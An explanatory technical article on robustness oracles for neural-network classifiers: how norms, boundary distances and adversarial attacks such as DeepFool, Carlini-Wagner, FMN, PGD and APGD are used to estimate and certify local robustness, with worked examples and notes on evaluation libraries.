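# Robustness oracles defined by adversarial attacks: measuring and certifying the local robustness of classifiers

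## What is a robustness oracle, and what question does it answer?

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "malicious" or "benign" for a program. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary test data, but a small, well-chosen change to an input can move it to another class even when a person sees no difference. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such changes to two groups. Biggio and colleagues asked how an attacker could evade a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

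A classifier is locally robust at an input if no adversarial example lies within a given distance of it. A robustness oracle is a procedure that reports either whether the classifier is robust within a given distance of an input or the distance up to which it is robust. Its users treat it as a black box. For example, the algorithms in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) explain a classifier's decision by repeatedly querying a "robustness oracle" to find out whether an adversarial example exists nearby when certain features are held fixed.

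A robustness oracle very often uses an adversarial attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example. The oracle's answer is supposed to cover every input in a region, but an attack tests only some of them.

### Distance and local robustness

The input space X is the set of inputs the classifier accepts, and f(x) is the class it assigns to an input x. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A network usually computes one score per class, and f(x) is the class with the highest score.

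Closeness needs a measure, and the usual choice is a norm of the difference r = x′ − x between the new input and the old one. Four norms are common. They can rate the same change very differently, as two alterations of a 28-by-28 image show:

| Norm | Size of the change r | One pixel changed by 0.5 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of coordinates that change | 1 | 784 |
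| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.5 | 7.84 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| L∞ | largest absolute change | 0.5 | 0.01 |

(L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double its L0 size, but the name has stuck.) The inputs within distance ε of x form a ball:

B(x, ε) = { x′ in X : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

In the plane this ball is a disc under L2, a square under L∞ and a diamond under L1. An adversarial example for x at radius ε is an input x′ in B(x, ε) with f(x′) ≠ f(x). Local robustness at x and ε means that the ball contains none:

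f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε)

Marro and Lombardi (2023) define it this way in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, and recent work such as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still uses the same condition.

Instead of fixing ε, one can ask how far away the nearest differently classified input lies. This is the boundary distance:

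d*(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : x′ in X and f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls d*(x) the "minimum adversarial distortion", and *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls it the "maximal safe radius". The classifier is locally robust at every ε below d*(x) and at no ε above it.

The formula uses an infimum rather than a minimum because a nearest point may not exist. If the other class consists of the points with x₁ > 1, its points can be arbitrarily close to the line x₁ = 1 but never on it. This problem doesn't arise on a computer, because image files and floating-point formats allow only finitely many inputs, so one of them attains the minimum. If the classifier gives every input the same class, d*(x) is infinite.

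### A changed class or a wrong class?

Nothing so far mentions the correct label. Many papers nevertheless describe an adversarial example as a misclassified input, and the two descriptions can part company. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the new prediction with. Let c(x) be the true class of x. Then x′ counts as adversarial under

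- prediction change, if f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- corrupted instance, if f(x′) ≠ c(x);
- error region, if f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

The definition of local robustness above uses prediction change. The three definitions agree when the classifier is right about x (f(x) = c(x)) and no change within ε alters the true class (c(x′) = c(x) throughout the ball), because all three then compare f(x′) with the same class. Only the error-region definition always guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake, but it is hard to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, the altered inputs usually have no labels.

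If the classifier misclassifies x, then under the corrupted-instance definition x is its own adversarial example, at distance zero, even though its boundary distance d*(x) may be large. A large d*(x) then means only that the wrong prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues describe this as the difference between a stable prediction and a correct one. The choice of definition matters less for headline figures such as robust accuracy, which in the ideal sense is the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and locally robust at ε. Since x lies in its own ball, requiring f(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball is equivalent to requiring both conditions. Average distances over a test set can differ between the definitions, so it matters whether an evaluation includes inputs the classifier already gets wrong.

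The other condition fails when ε is large enough for a perturbation to change the input's true class, so even a perfect classifier looks fragile. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) notes that if the definition compares f(x′) with the label of x, a classifier identical to the true labelling can still have positive robust risk, because some inputs lie close to a real border between classes.

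The opposite failure, in which the prediction stays the same when the correct label changes, is worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took a handwritten-digit classifier proven to keep its correct prediction on 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of size up to 0.4. They altered digits within that radius to make people read them as different digits, and succeeded for 37% of the images altered by an algorithm and 88% of those altered by hand. The model agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones. An attack that searches for changed predictions could not have exposed this failure.

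The same paper calls the source of true labels a "labeling oracle", which can be confused with a robustness oracle. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017) likewise defines an oracle as a decision process that generates ground-truth labels, such as a group of human annotators, and requires an adversarial example to have the same true label as the original input. An oracle in this sense gives the correct label, while a robustness oracle determines only whether the classifier's answer changes.

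### A classifier with an exact formula

For a linear classifier the boundary distance needs no search. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with the sign of the score deciding between two classes. A change r brings x to the boundary when w·r = −s(x). Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of given size can move the score:

|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Every r that reaches the boundary therefore has size at least |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q, and some r has exactly that size. So

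d*(x) = |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L∞ is L1.

For a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score at x = (2, 1) is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. In L2, the norm of the weights is √(9 + 16) = 5, so d*(x) = 5/5 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2). In L∞, the denominator is the L1 norm of the weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so d*(x) = 5/7, or about 0.71. Lowering both coordinates by 5/7 brings the score to zero. At ε = 0.8, this classifier is therefore robust at x in L2 but not in L∞, so a robustness figure means very little unless its norm is stated.

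With more than two classes, one divides the score gap to each rival class by the dual norm of the difference in weights and takes the smallest result. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derive these formulas in *DeepFool* and build an attack on them by repeatedly approximating a network as linear around the current point. The result is exact for a linear classifier, but they state that for a network the procedure is greedy and may not converge to the smallest change.

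### One question, two forms

A yes/no oracle takes x and ε and returns "robust" or "not robust". A distance oracle takes x alone and returns d*(x). The classifier is robust if ε is smaller than d*(x) and not robust if ε is larger. If they are equal, the answer is "not robust" whenever some input attains the distance.

Estimating the distance d*(x) from the oracle's answers takes several calls. Robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller radius, so the answer switches only once as ε grows, and bisection can locate the switch. Suppose the true distance is 0.35 and the oracle has already returned "not robust" at ε = 1. The next four calls return "not robust" at 0.5, "robust" at 0.25, "not robust" at 0.375 and "robust" at 0.3125, which places d*(x) between 0.3125 and 0.375. Ten such calls would narrow the interval to about 0.001. Brau and colleagues mention using bisection this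 way with a complete verifier, a program that returns a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust at ε. They assume a bounded input space, which provides the initial upper limit.

Bisection depends on consistent answers across radii. An attack run from scratch at each radius may find an adversarial example at 0.4 but miss it at 0.5, and the search then converges to the wrong radius.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fit both forms into one scheme, which they take from formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and other systems. The network is the system, the adversary is the environment in which it runs, and robustness is the specification. To show that the network fails at x, the adversary must find an x′ that meets three constraints:

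1. Admissibility: x′ belongs to a set of permitted inputs, for instance images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.
2. Distance: x′ is no further than α from x, under a norm or some other measure.
3. Target behaviour: moving from x to x′ changes the output in a stated way, by at least an amount β.

The adversary can then minimise α to find the closest input that changes the prediction, which answers the distance form of the question. Or it can fix α and maximise β, usually a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. This answers the yes/no form if the loss is suitable, such as the highest score of any other class minus the score of the current class. If the maximum of that loss over the ball is negative, the class never changes within the ball. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists the same pair as the two common measures of robustness: the worst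 loss within a fixed budget and the average or median smallest distance.

The third constraint also allows narrower goals, such as that of a targeted attack, which has to reach one chosen class. The nearest input of that class may be much farther from x than the nearest input of some other class, so even a perfect targeted search can return a distance greater than d*(x).

### The attack inside the oracle

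The constraints help to distinguish the threat model from the attack, which discussions of robustness often merge. The threat model is the set of allowed changes, which the admissibility and distance constraints describe. The attack is the algorithm that searches this set. Carlini and colleagues use "threat model" more widely, for all assumptions about an adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, with the allowed changes among the capabilities. While a new attack can change only the answer to a robustness question, a new threat model changes the question itself, as the move from L2 to L∞ did for the linear classifier. Carlini and colleagues therefore point out that an adversarial example with an L∞ size under 0.1 may be worth knowing about, but does not refute a claim that a defence withstands L2 changes of size up to 1.5.

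Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it always returns the closest adversarial example, and heuristic otherwise. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact attack to compute the L∞ distance to the decision boundary for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For each class other than the predicted one, the attack solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the smallest change that raises that class's score to the predicted class's score. The size of the smallest change across all these classes is the distance to the boundary. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists in an L∞ ball is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm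 is fast in every case, and people mostly run heuristic attacks on large networks.

Let d_A(x) be the attack distance, the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example that attack A finds, or infinity if it finds none. This number can never be too small:

If A finds x_A, then f(x_A) ≠ f(x), so x_A is one of the inputs over which d*(x) takes the infimum.

Hence d*(x) ≤ ‖x_A − x‖ = d_A(x), and if A finds nothing, d_A(x) = ∞ and the inequality holds anyway.

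Weng and colleagues make the same observation and add that the upper bound depends on the attack that produced it. But a security guarantee needs a lower bound, as *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) explains.

An attack-based oracle's "not robust" answer is therefore much more trustworthy than its "robust" answer, because it comes with an input that anyone can feed to the classifier to confirm it. A "robust" answer means only that the attack found no adversarial example within distance ε. If some input attains the boundary distance, this answer is wrong exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε < d_A(x).

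### The half-plane and the disc

A small example shows how wide that interval can be. A classifier assigns each point in the plane to class A or class B. Class B is the half-plane x₁ ≥ 1 together with a disc of radius 0.05 centred at (0, 0.4), and class A is everything else. The input is the origin, which is in class A.

The half-plane is 1.00 away. The disc's centre is 0.4 away and its edge comes 0.05 closer, so the nearest point of class B is (0, 0.35) and d*(x) = 0.35 in L2. (L1 and L∞ happen to give the same two distances, so the norm is not to blame for what follows.)

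Now suppose that the attack moves straight toward the half-plane, perhaps because the classifier's scores near the origin slope that way and are unaffected by the disc. It reaches (1, 0) and returns d_A(x) = 1.00, nearly three times the true distance. At ε = 0.2, the resulting oracle correctly returns "robust". At ε = 0.5, it still returns "robust", which is wrong because (0, 0.35) lies inside the ball and belongs to class B. The oracle makes this mistake at every radius from 0.35 up to, but not including, 1.

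The attack's output doesn't reveal the error. The point (1, 0) is a real adversarial example at distance 1.00, and checking it only confirms that. Random sampling would help here because the disc fills 1% of the area of the ball of radius 0.5, so at least one of a hundred uniform samples from that ball would hit the disc with a probability of about 63%. But in n dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the radius fills only 10⁻ⁿ of the volume, so random sampling is useless for a 784-pixel image.

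People who build test cases for verifiers run into the same problem. Troxell and colleagues report that VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, treats a case as robust when no entrant finds a valid counterexample, even if some entrants ran out of time. They wanted cases whose answers do not depend on the entrants. In one construction, they pick a point on a network's decision boundary, move an L∞ distance of 0.02 away from it, and ask whether the network is robust within a slightly smaller radius of the new point. The known boundary point is then outside the ball, but another part of the boundary may still pass through it, like the disc. So they search the ball from 50 random starting points for any sign of the boundary and discard the case if they find one. This search is also heuristic and could miss a small enough region too.

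## How does an attack search produce a distance?

An attack tries to keep the new input close to x while moving the classifier towards assigning it another class. These goals conflict because a larger change to x makes it easier to leave the original class. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack implementations, sorts attacks into two families according to which goal they optimise and which they treat as a constraint.

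A minimum-norm attack minimises the size of the change:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ in X

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and tries to make the prediction as bad as possible inside the ball:

maximise ℓ(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ in X

These are the distance form and the yes/no form of the robustness question, where ℓ is the loss. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance directly. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) points out that one run per input is therefore enough to estimate robust accuracy at every radius ε, by counting the correctly classified inputs whose distance exceeds ε. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each new radius.

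Most attacks in both families follow gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to the input gives the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate, and one backward pass through the network computes it. The predicted class has no useful gradient because it stays constant until it switches to another class, so the attack needs a smoother quantity to follow.

### Three losses

Let z_j be the classifier's raw score, or logit, for class j, and let y be the class that the attack tries to leave. Three losses are common:

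- Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j) is the probability the network gives to class y.
- The difference of logits is the highest score of any other class minus z_y.
- The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides that difference by the gap between the largest and the third-largest score.

The difference of logits is positive exactly when another class has overtaken y. With more than two classes, cross-entropy has no single value at which this happens. It also has a numerical weakness, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace to its gradient:

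(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_j ∇z_j, summed over the classes j other than y

If the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other p_j is almost 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying all the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction. With three classes, of which y has the highest score:

| Scores | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits | DLR |
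|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

Croce and Hein designed the DLR so that this rescaling would not affect it, but the design requires at least three classes.

### DeepFool: repeated linearisation

DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack from 2015, starts from the exact formula for linear classifiers. For a two-class score s, it replaces s near the current point x_i by its tangent, s(x_i) + ∇s(x_i)·r, and takes the smallest step r that brings the tangent to zero. In L2 this is

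r_i = − s(x_i) ∇s(x_i) / ‖∇s(x_i)‖²

The attack moves to x_i + r_i, computes a new tangent there and repeats until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this is Newton's method for finding a root of s. With more than two classes, each round computes the linearised distance to every rival class and steps toward the nearest. Because the points often converge to the boundary without crossing it, the attack multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end.

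Take the score s(x) = x₂² − x₁ + 1, with class A where s is positive and class B elsewhere. Class B is then the inside of a parabola that opens to the right from its tip at (1, 0). The input is (0, 1), in class A. Three steps give:

| Step | Current point | Score | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | (0.400, −0.800) |
| 2 | (0.400, 0.200) | 0.640 | (−1, 0.400) | (0.552, −0.221) |
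| 3 | (0.952, −0.021) | 0.049 | (−1, −0.041) | (0.049, 0.002) |

The third move ends at about (1.000, −0.019), where the score is 0.000004, so the point is still just inside class A. Multiplying the total change by 1.02 gives (1.020, −0.039), where the score is −0.019. This point is in class B, and the attack returns a distance of 1.456.

The point (1.11, 0.31) also belongs to class B, with a score of −0.014, and lies only 1.307 from the input. The true boundary distance is 1.295, at about (1.098, 0.313), so the distance DeepFool returns is 12% too large, and only 2 of those percentage points come from the final multiplication.

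The rest comes from how DeepFool chooses its steps. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the tangent's zero line, and the calculation doesn't use the original input after the first step. At the point on a smooth boundary nearest the input, the line back to the input meets the boundary at a right angle, so the change is parallel to the gradient. This holds at (1.098, 0.313), where the change is (1.098, −0.687) and the gradient is (−1, 0.626). At DeepFool's endpoint, the change is diagonal but the gradient is almost horizontal, so a small move along the boundary would bring the point closer to the input. Unlike the example of the half-plane and the disc, this one has no hidden region of class B.

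### Carlini–Wagner: a price on failure

Szegedy and colleagues had already used another approach: they moved the change of class from the constraints into the objective. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack that became a standard reference. For a target class t, its L2 version solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(highest score of any class other than t − z_t, 0)

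The second term is a penalty that becomes zero once t has the top score. It replaces the condition "the class must be t" because gradient descent can reduce a penalty but can't work with that condition.

The weight c sets how much the penalty counts. For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives x = (2, 1) a score of 5, and moving x a distance u straight toward the boundary lowers the score to 5 − 5u. If the penalty is the positive part of the score, the attack minimises u² + c(5 − 5u) for u up to 1, and the minimum is at u = 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the search stops halfway to the boundary, at a score of 2.5, and the class doesn't change. With c = 0.4, it reaches the boundary at the correct distance of 1.

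On this classifier, a larger c does no harm if the minimisation is exact. On a network, a large c makes the first gradient steps move quickly toward the target class with almost no constraint on distance, so the search may settle on a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their tests, this choice gave a result within 5% of that for the best c 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. The procedure takes a lot of computation. When they compared versions of the objective, they tried 20 values of c per input and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each.

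Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so the attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w_i) + 1) and optimises w_i, which can take any value. It restarts from random points around x, no further away than the best adversarial example so far, to escape poor local solutions. Each run targets one class, so estimating d*(x) takes a run for each of the other classes, and the estimate is the smallest distance found.

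The L∞ version needs a different distance term. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest coordinate of the change, so gradient descent can oscillate between two coordinates, shrinking one while the other grows past it. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every coordinate that exceeds a threshold, and multiply the threshold by 0.9 each time all coordinates are below it.

### FMN: a ball that shrinks and grows

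More recent minimum-norm attacks avoid the search for c by adjusting a radius during a single run. The L2 attack DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm) does this by rescaling the change to the current radius at each step. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extend the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Their attack, FMN, follows the margin m = z_y − (highest other score), which is the difference of logits with its sign reversed. Each iteration first updates the radius ε:

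- If the attack has not found an adversarial example yet, ε becomes ‖δ‖ + m/‖∇m‖_q, where δ is the current change and q marks the dual norm. This is DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance still to go.
- If it has found one before but the current point is not adversarial, ε grows by a small fraction γ.
- If the current point is adversarial, ε shrinks by the fraction γ, or to the size of the best change so far if that is smaller.

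Then it updates the change itself:

δ ← δ − α ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂

and projects the result back into the ball of radius ε and into the permitted input range. Dividing by the gradient's length keeps a very large or very small gradient from dictating the size of the step. Both α and γ decrease over the run along a cosine curve, so the point at first swings widely across the boundary and later settles on it.

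In the parabola example, FMN's first radius is 2/√5, or about 0.894, the same as the length of DeepFool's first step. Unlike DeepFool, once FMN reaches class B, it lowers the margin inside a ball centred on the original input. This moves the point along the edge of the ball, up and to the right from where DeepFool stopped, and deeper into class B, so ε can shrink. FMN stops making progress when the gradient and the change point in opposite directions, which they did not at DeepFool's endpoint. Pintor and colleagues claim only a local optimum, since a separate region such as the disc could be closer.

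Versions of an attack with the same name can differ in their details. The original FMN algorithm starts with a radius of ε = 0 and applies the linear estimate immediately, while the version described in *HO-FMN* (2024), a method for tuning FMN's settings, starts with an infinite radius, so its first steps are unconstrained.

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are now mostly historical references and baselines. *AttackBench* ranks several implementations of DeepFool near the bottom, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness with a pool of attacks that includes neither method. The pool contains FMN, DDN, the L0 attack σ-zero, three other minimum-norm methods and an adapted version of APGD, originally a fixed-budget attack.

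### Fixed-budget attacks and the search over ε

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)). The sign moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down, and this raises the linearised loss as much as any L∞ change of that size can. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + η · sign(∇ℓ(x_k)) )

The step size η is fixed. The projection P moves any out-of-range pixel to the nearest value that is both within ε of x_i and between 0 and 1. The gradient describes the loss only near the current point, so the attack recomputes it after each small step to follow a curved loss. Many users start from a random point in the ball so that repeated runs can explore different parts of it.

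Croce and Hein object that PGD's results depend heavily on η, that its loss often stops improving after a few iterations, and that it has no way to react when this happens. Their adaptive version, APGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and adds momentum: each update is 75% the new projected step and 25% a repeat of the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

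1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far, because a finer search makes most sense there. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search can therefore explore the ball with large steps before it narrows, and the user only has to choose the number of iterations.

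Maximising the loss does not yet yield a useful distance, because it tends to push the point as far out as the ball allows. At ε = 8/255 (eight brightness levels of an ordinary image), a successful run may return a point almost 8/255 away even if the boundary is only 2/255 away. To obtain a distance, one has to reduce ε until the attack fails. Carlini and Wagner did this for the fast gradient sign method, searching for the smallest ε that worked and recording a failure if none did. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets even a very large ε left some inputs correctly classified.

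Cinà and colleagues run the attack ten times per input. For L∞, they start at ε = 1/255 and double the radius after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one radile that fails and one that succeeds, then bisect between them. Suppose an attack succeeds only at radii of 5.3/255 or more. In units of 1/255, the runs fail at 1, 2 and 4, succeed at 8 and 6, fail at 5, succeed at 5.5, fail at 5.25, and succeed at 5.375 and 5.3125. The ten runs share a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes, so each run has about 100 gradient steps.

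APGD_min, which Scionis and colleagues adapted from APGD, avoids these repeated runs. It keeps APGD's steps but adjusts ε for each input during the run, much as FMN does. The original APGD is still widely used as part of AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, still uses AutoAttack. AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at one radius and returns no distance for individual inputs, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten radii for each model and interpolate between the results to estimate a whole curve.

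### Searching without gradients

Some classifiers, such as those behind an online service, reveal only their scores or only the predicted class. With scores, an attack can compute the loss at any point and estimate the gradient by nudging one coordinate at a time, but the estimate takes hundreds of queries per step for a 784-pixel image. Square Attack, the only member of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, uses random search instead. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that increase the loss. Croce and Hein allow it 5,000 queries per input.

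If only labels are visible, the search gets no guidance until the class changes, so it starts from an input that already belongs to another class and moves back toward the original. In the parabola example, it might start from (4, 1). Bisecting the line back to (0, 1) finds the boundary at (2, 1), which is a valid adversarial example but lies at distance 2. HopSkipJump improves on such a point by repeating three steps, which the AI governance company Holistic AI summarises as estimating the gradient's direction, choosing a step size and finding the boundary by binary search. Labels are enough to estimate the direction because small random nudges from a boundary point land in one class or the other, and the nudges that land in the new class point, on average, toward it.

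### From a search to an oracle

An attack visits hundreds or thousands of points, and a distance oracle must reduce them to one number. The procedure around the attack can be short:

1. Record the class of x and set the best distance to infinity.
2. For each candidate, make sure that it is a valid input, and ask the classifier for its class.
3. If the class differs and the candidate is closer than the best one so far, save the candidate and its distance.
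4. Stop when the query budget runs out, and return the saved point and distance, or report a failure.

The validity check has to cover rounding as well as range. Attacks treat pixels as real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores only 256 brightness levels, and rounding to the nearest level can push a point that barely crossed the boundary back to its old class. Carlini and Wagner found changes so small that rounding could undo them, so they rounded each result and, if the attack then failed, changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again. An oracle for real image files should therefore check the class and measure the distance after rounding.

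Saving the best point matters because the last point is often worse. FMN is designed to step back and forth across the boundary, so its last point may even belong to the original class. Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations still return the last point. Their benchmark wraps the classifier in a layer that checks every query and saves the closest adversarial example, whatever the attack returns. The same rule applies to the search over ε, where the closest success across all runs is a valid upper bound on d*(x) even if the attack succeeds at one radius and fails at a larger one.

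The wrapper also counts queries. Iterations are a poor measure of computation because attacks differ in how many forward and backward passes they need per iteration. Once an attack has used up its query budget, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack's code runs to the end without making further progress.

If the attack fails to find an adversarial example, the output should show that. Infinity is a convenient value to return because the input then counts as robust to this attack at every ε. An average distance can't include infinity, however. Carlini and Wagner average over successes and report the success rate beside the result. Without that rate, the average can be badly misleading.

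### Attack distances in software

Several libraries offer such measures as ready-made functions. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module, the function empirical_robustness takes a classifier, a set of inputs, an attack's name and, optionally, its settings. It runs the attack and returns one average, using the attack's own norm if it has one and L2 otherwise. With a heuristic attack, this average describes only the changes that the attack found, so the documentation overstates the result by equating it with the smallest change an attacker needs to succeed. A different attack can give a different average for the same classifier.

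The documentation links the metric to the DeepFool paper, where Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the size of each change by the size of the input and average over the test set. The toolbox's metric uses the same ratio but averages only over inputs on which the attack succeeded. Suppose ten inputs all have size 1. A weak attack succeeds on five of them at distance 0.1 and fails on the rest, so the metric is 0.1. A stronger attack finds the same five examples and also succeeds on the other five at distance 0.5, so the metric rises to 0.3 and the same classifier appears three times as robust.

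A function of the same name in Holistic AI's library takes adversarial inputs that the user has already generated, so the call doesn't include a choice of attack.

Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, offers a more general tool called MinParamPerturbation. The user supplies any attack or other alteration, names the parameter that controls its strength, and sets a range and a step. The tool searches for the smallest parameter value that causes a wrong prediction, either by trying the values in order or by bisection, and can try each value several times if the attack is random. It returns the altered input and the parameter value, or a pair of empty values if the search fails. The parameter value is a distance only if the parameter measures distance. In Captum's example, the parameter is the standard deviation of random noise, so a user who wants d_A(x) has to compute it from the altered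 input.

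## Why do two attacks give different distances for the same input?

Two attacks can overshoot the boundary distance by different amounts even when the classifier is linear. Take three classes in the plane with these scores:

z₁ = 0, z₂ = x₁ − 1, z₃ = −2x₂ − 1.6

At the origin the scores are 0, −1 and −1.6, so the classifier chooses class 1. Class 2 begins at the line x₁ = 1 and class 3 at the line x₂ = −0.8, so d*(x) = 0.80 in L2. Three searches that all start at the origin end at different distances:

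- An attack that increases the difference of logits follows the rival with the highest score, which is class 2. It moves right and returns (1, 0), at distance 1.00.
- An attack that increases cross-entropy follows both rivals, weighted by their probabilities. Class 3's score changes twice as fast, so the path bends downward. With very small steps it enters class 3 at about (0.45, −0.80), at distance 0.92.
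- DeepFool divides each score gap by the length of the matching gradient, which gives 1.00 for class 2 and 0.80 for class 3. It goes straight down and returns 0.80, or 0.816 after its final multiplication by 1.02.

The point (1, 0) is a local minimum because no adversarial example near it is closer to the origin, so an attack that improves its result by small moves will stay there. The second attack's endpoint is not a local minimum, since moving left along the boundary would reduce the distance to 0.80, but that takes more steps. The boundary of a ReLU network also consists of flat pieces, but it has far more of them, so there are many more places where an attack can stop at a local minimum.

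### How the settings steer the search

A different starting point can lead to a different minimum. In the example, class 3 outscores class 2 in about a third of the disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the first attack starts at a random point in that third, it moves toward class 3 instead. With five random starts, the chance that at least one is in that third is about 87%. Carlini and colleagues report that random starts can reduce the distance an attack finds by 10%, and that ten or more starting points have worked well in practice.

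The step size limits how closely an attack can approach the boundary. With a fixed step of 0.6, the first attack jumps from (0.6, 0) to (1.2, 0) and returns 1.20. A step of 0.01 would be far more precise but need about a hundred iterations. APGD and FMN therefore start with large steps and shrink them.

Croce and Hein measured the effects of the step size and the loss on 43 classifiers built to resist L∞ changes. They ran PGD with three fixed step sizes, with and without momentum, and compared it with APGD, which adapts its step size. With cross-entropy, the average estimated robust accuracy was 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best and 54.0% under APGD. It fell to 48.5% when APGD used the DLR loss instead. The loss therefore mattered more than the step-size schedule on these models, partly because the gradients of cross-entropy nearly vanish on some of them.

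Aiming an attack at particular classes also changes the result. In the linear example, an attack aimed at class 3 would find the nearest boundary at once. Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD, restarted five times, with runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For one classifier, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted runs and 35.9% under the targeted ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the untargeted runs were usually stronger.

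An attack that runs out of computation returns whatever it has found so far. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations to see whether the results improve. They say that gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations at an L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but that some evaluations have needed a million. A comparison at a single budget can favour whichever attack is quicker at the start, so *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) plots each attack's median distance against the number of queries.

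### Attack pools

An evaluator can avoid choosing one attack by running several on each input and keeping the smallest distance. Suppose that attacks A and B return the following distances for three correctly classified inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Attack B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Pool of both | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 33% |

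Each attack succeeds within a distance of 0.19 on one input, but the input is different for each attack. Robust accuracy measured with only the stronger attack would be 67%, twice the figure from pooling the attacks.

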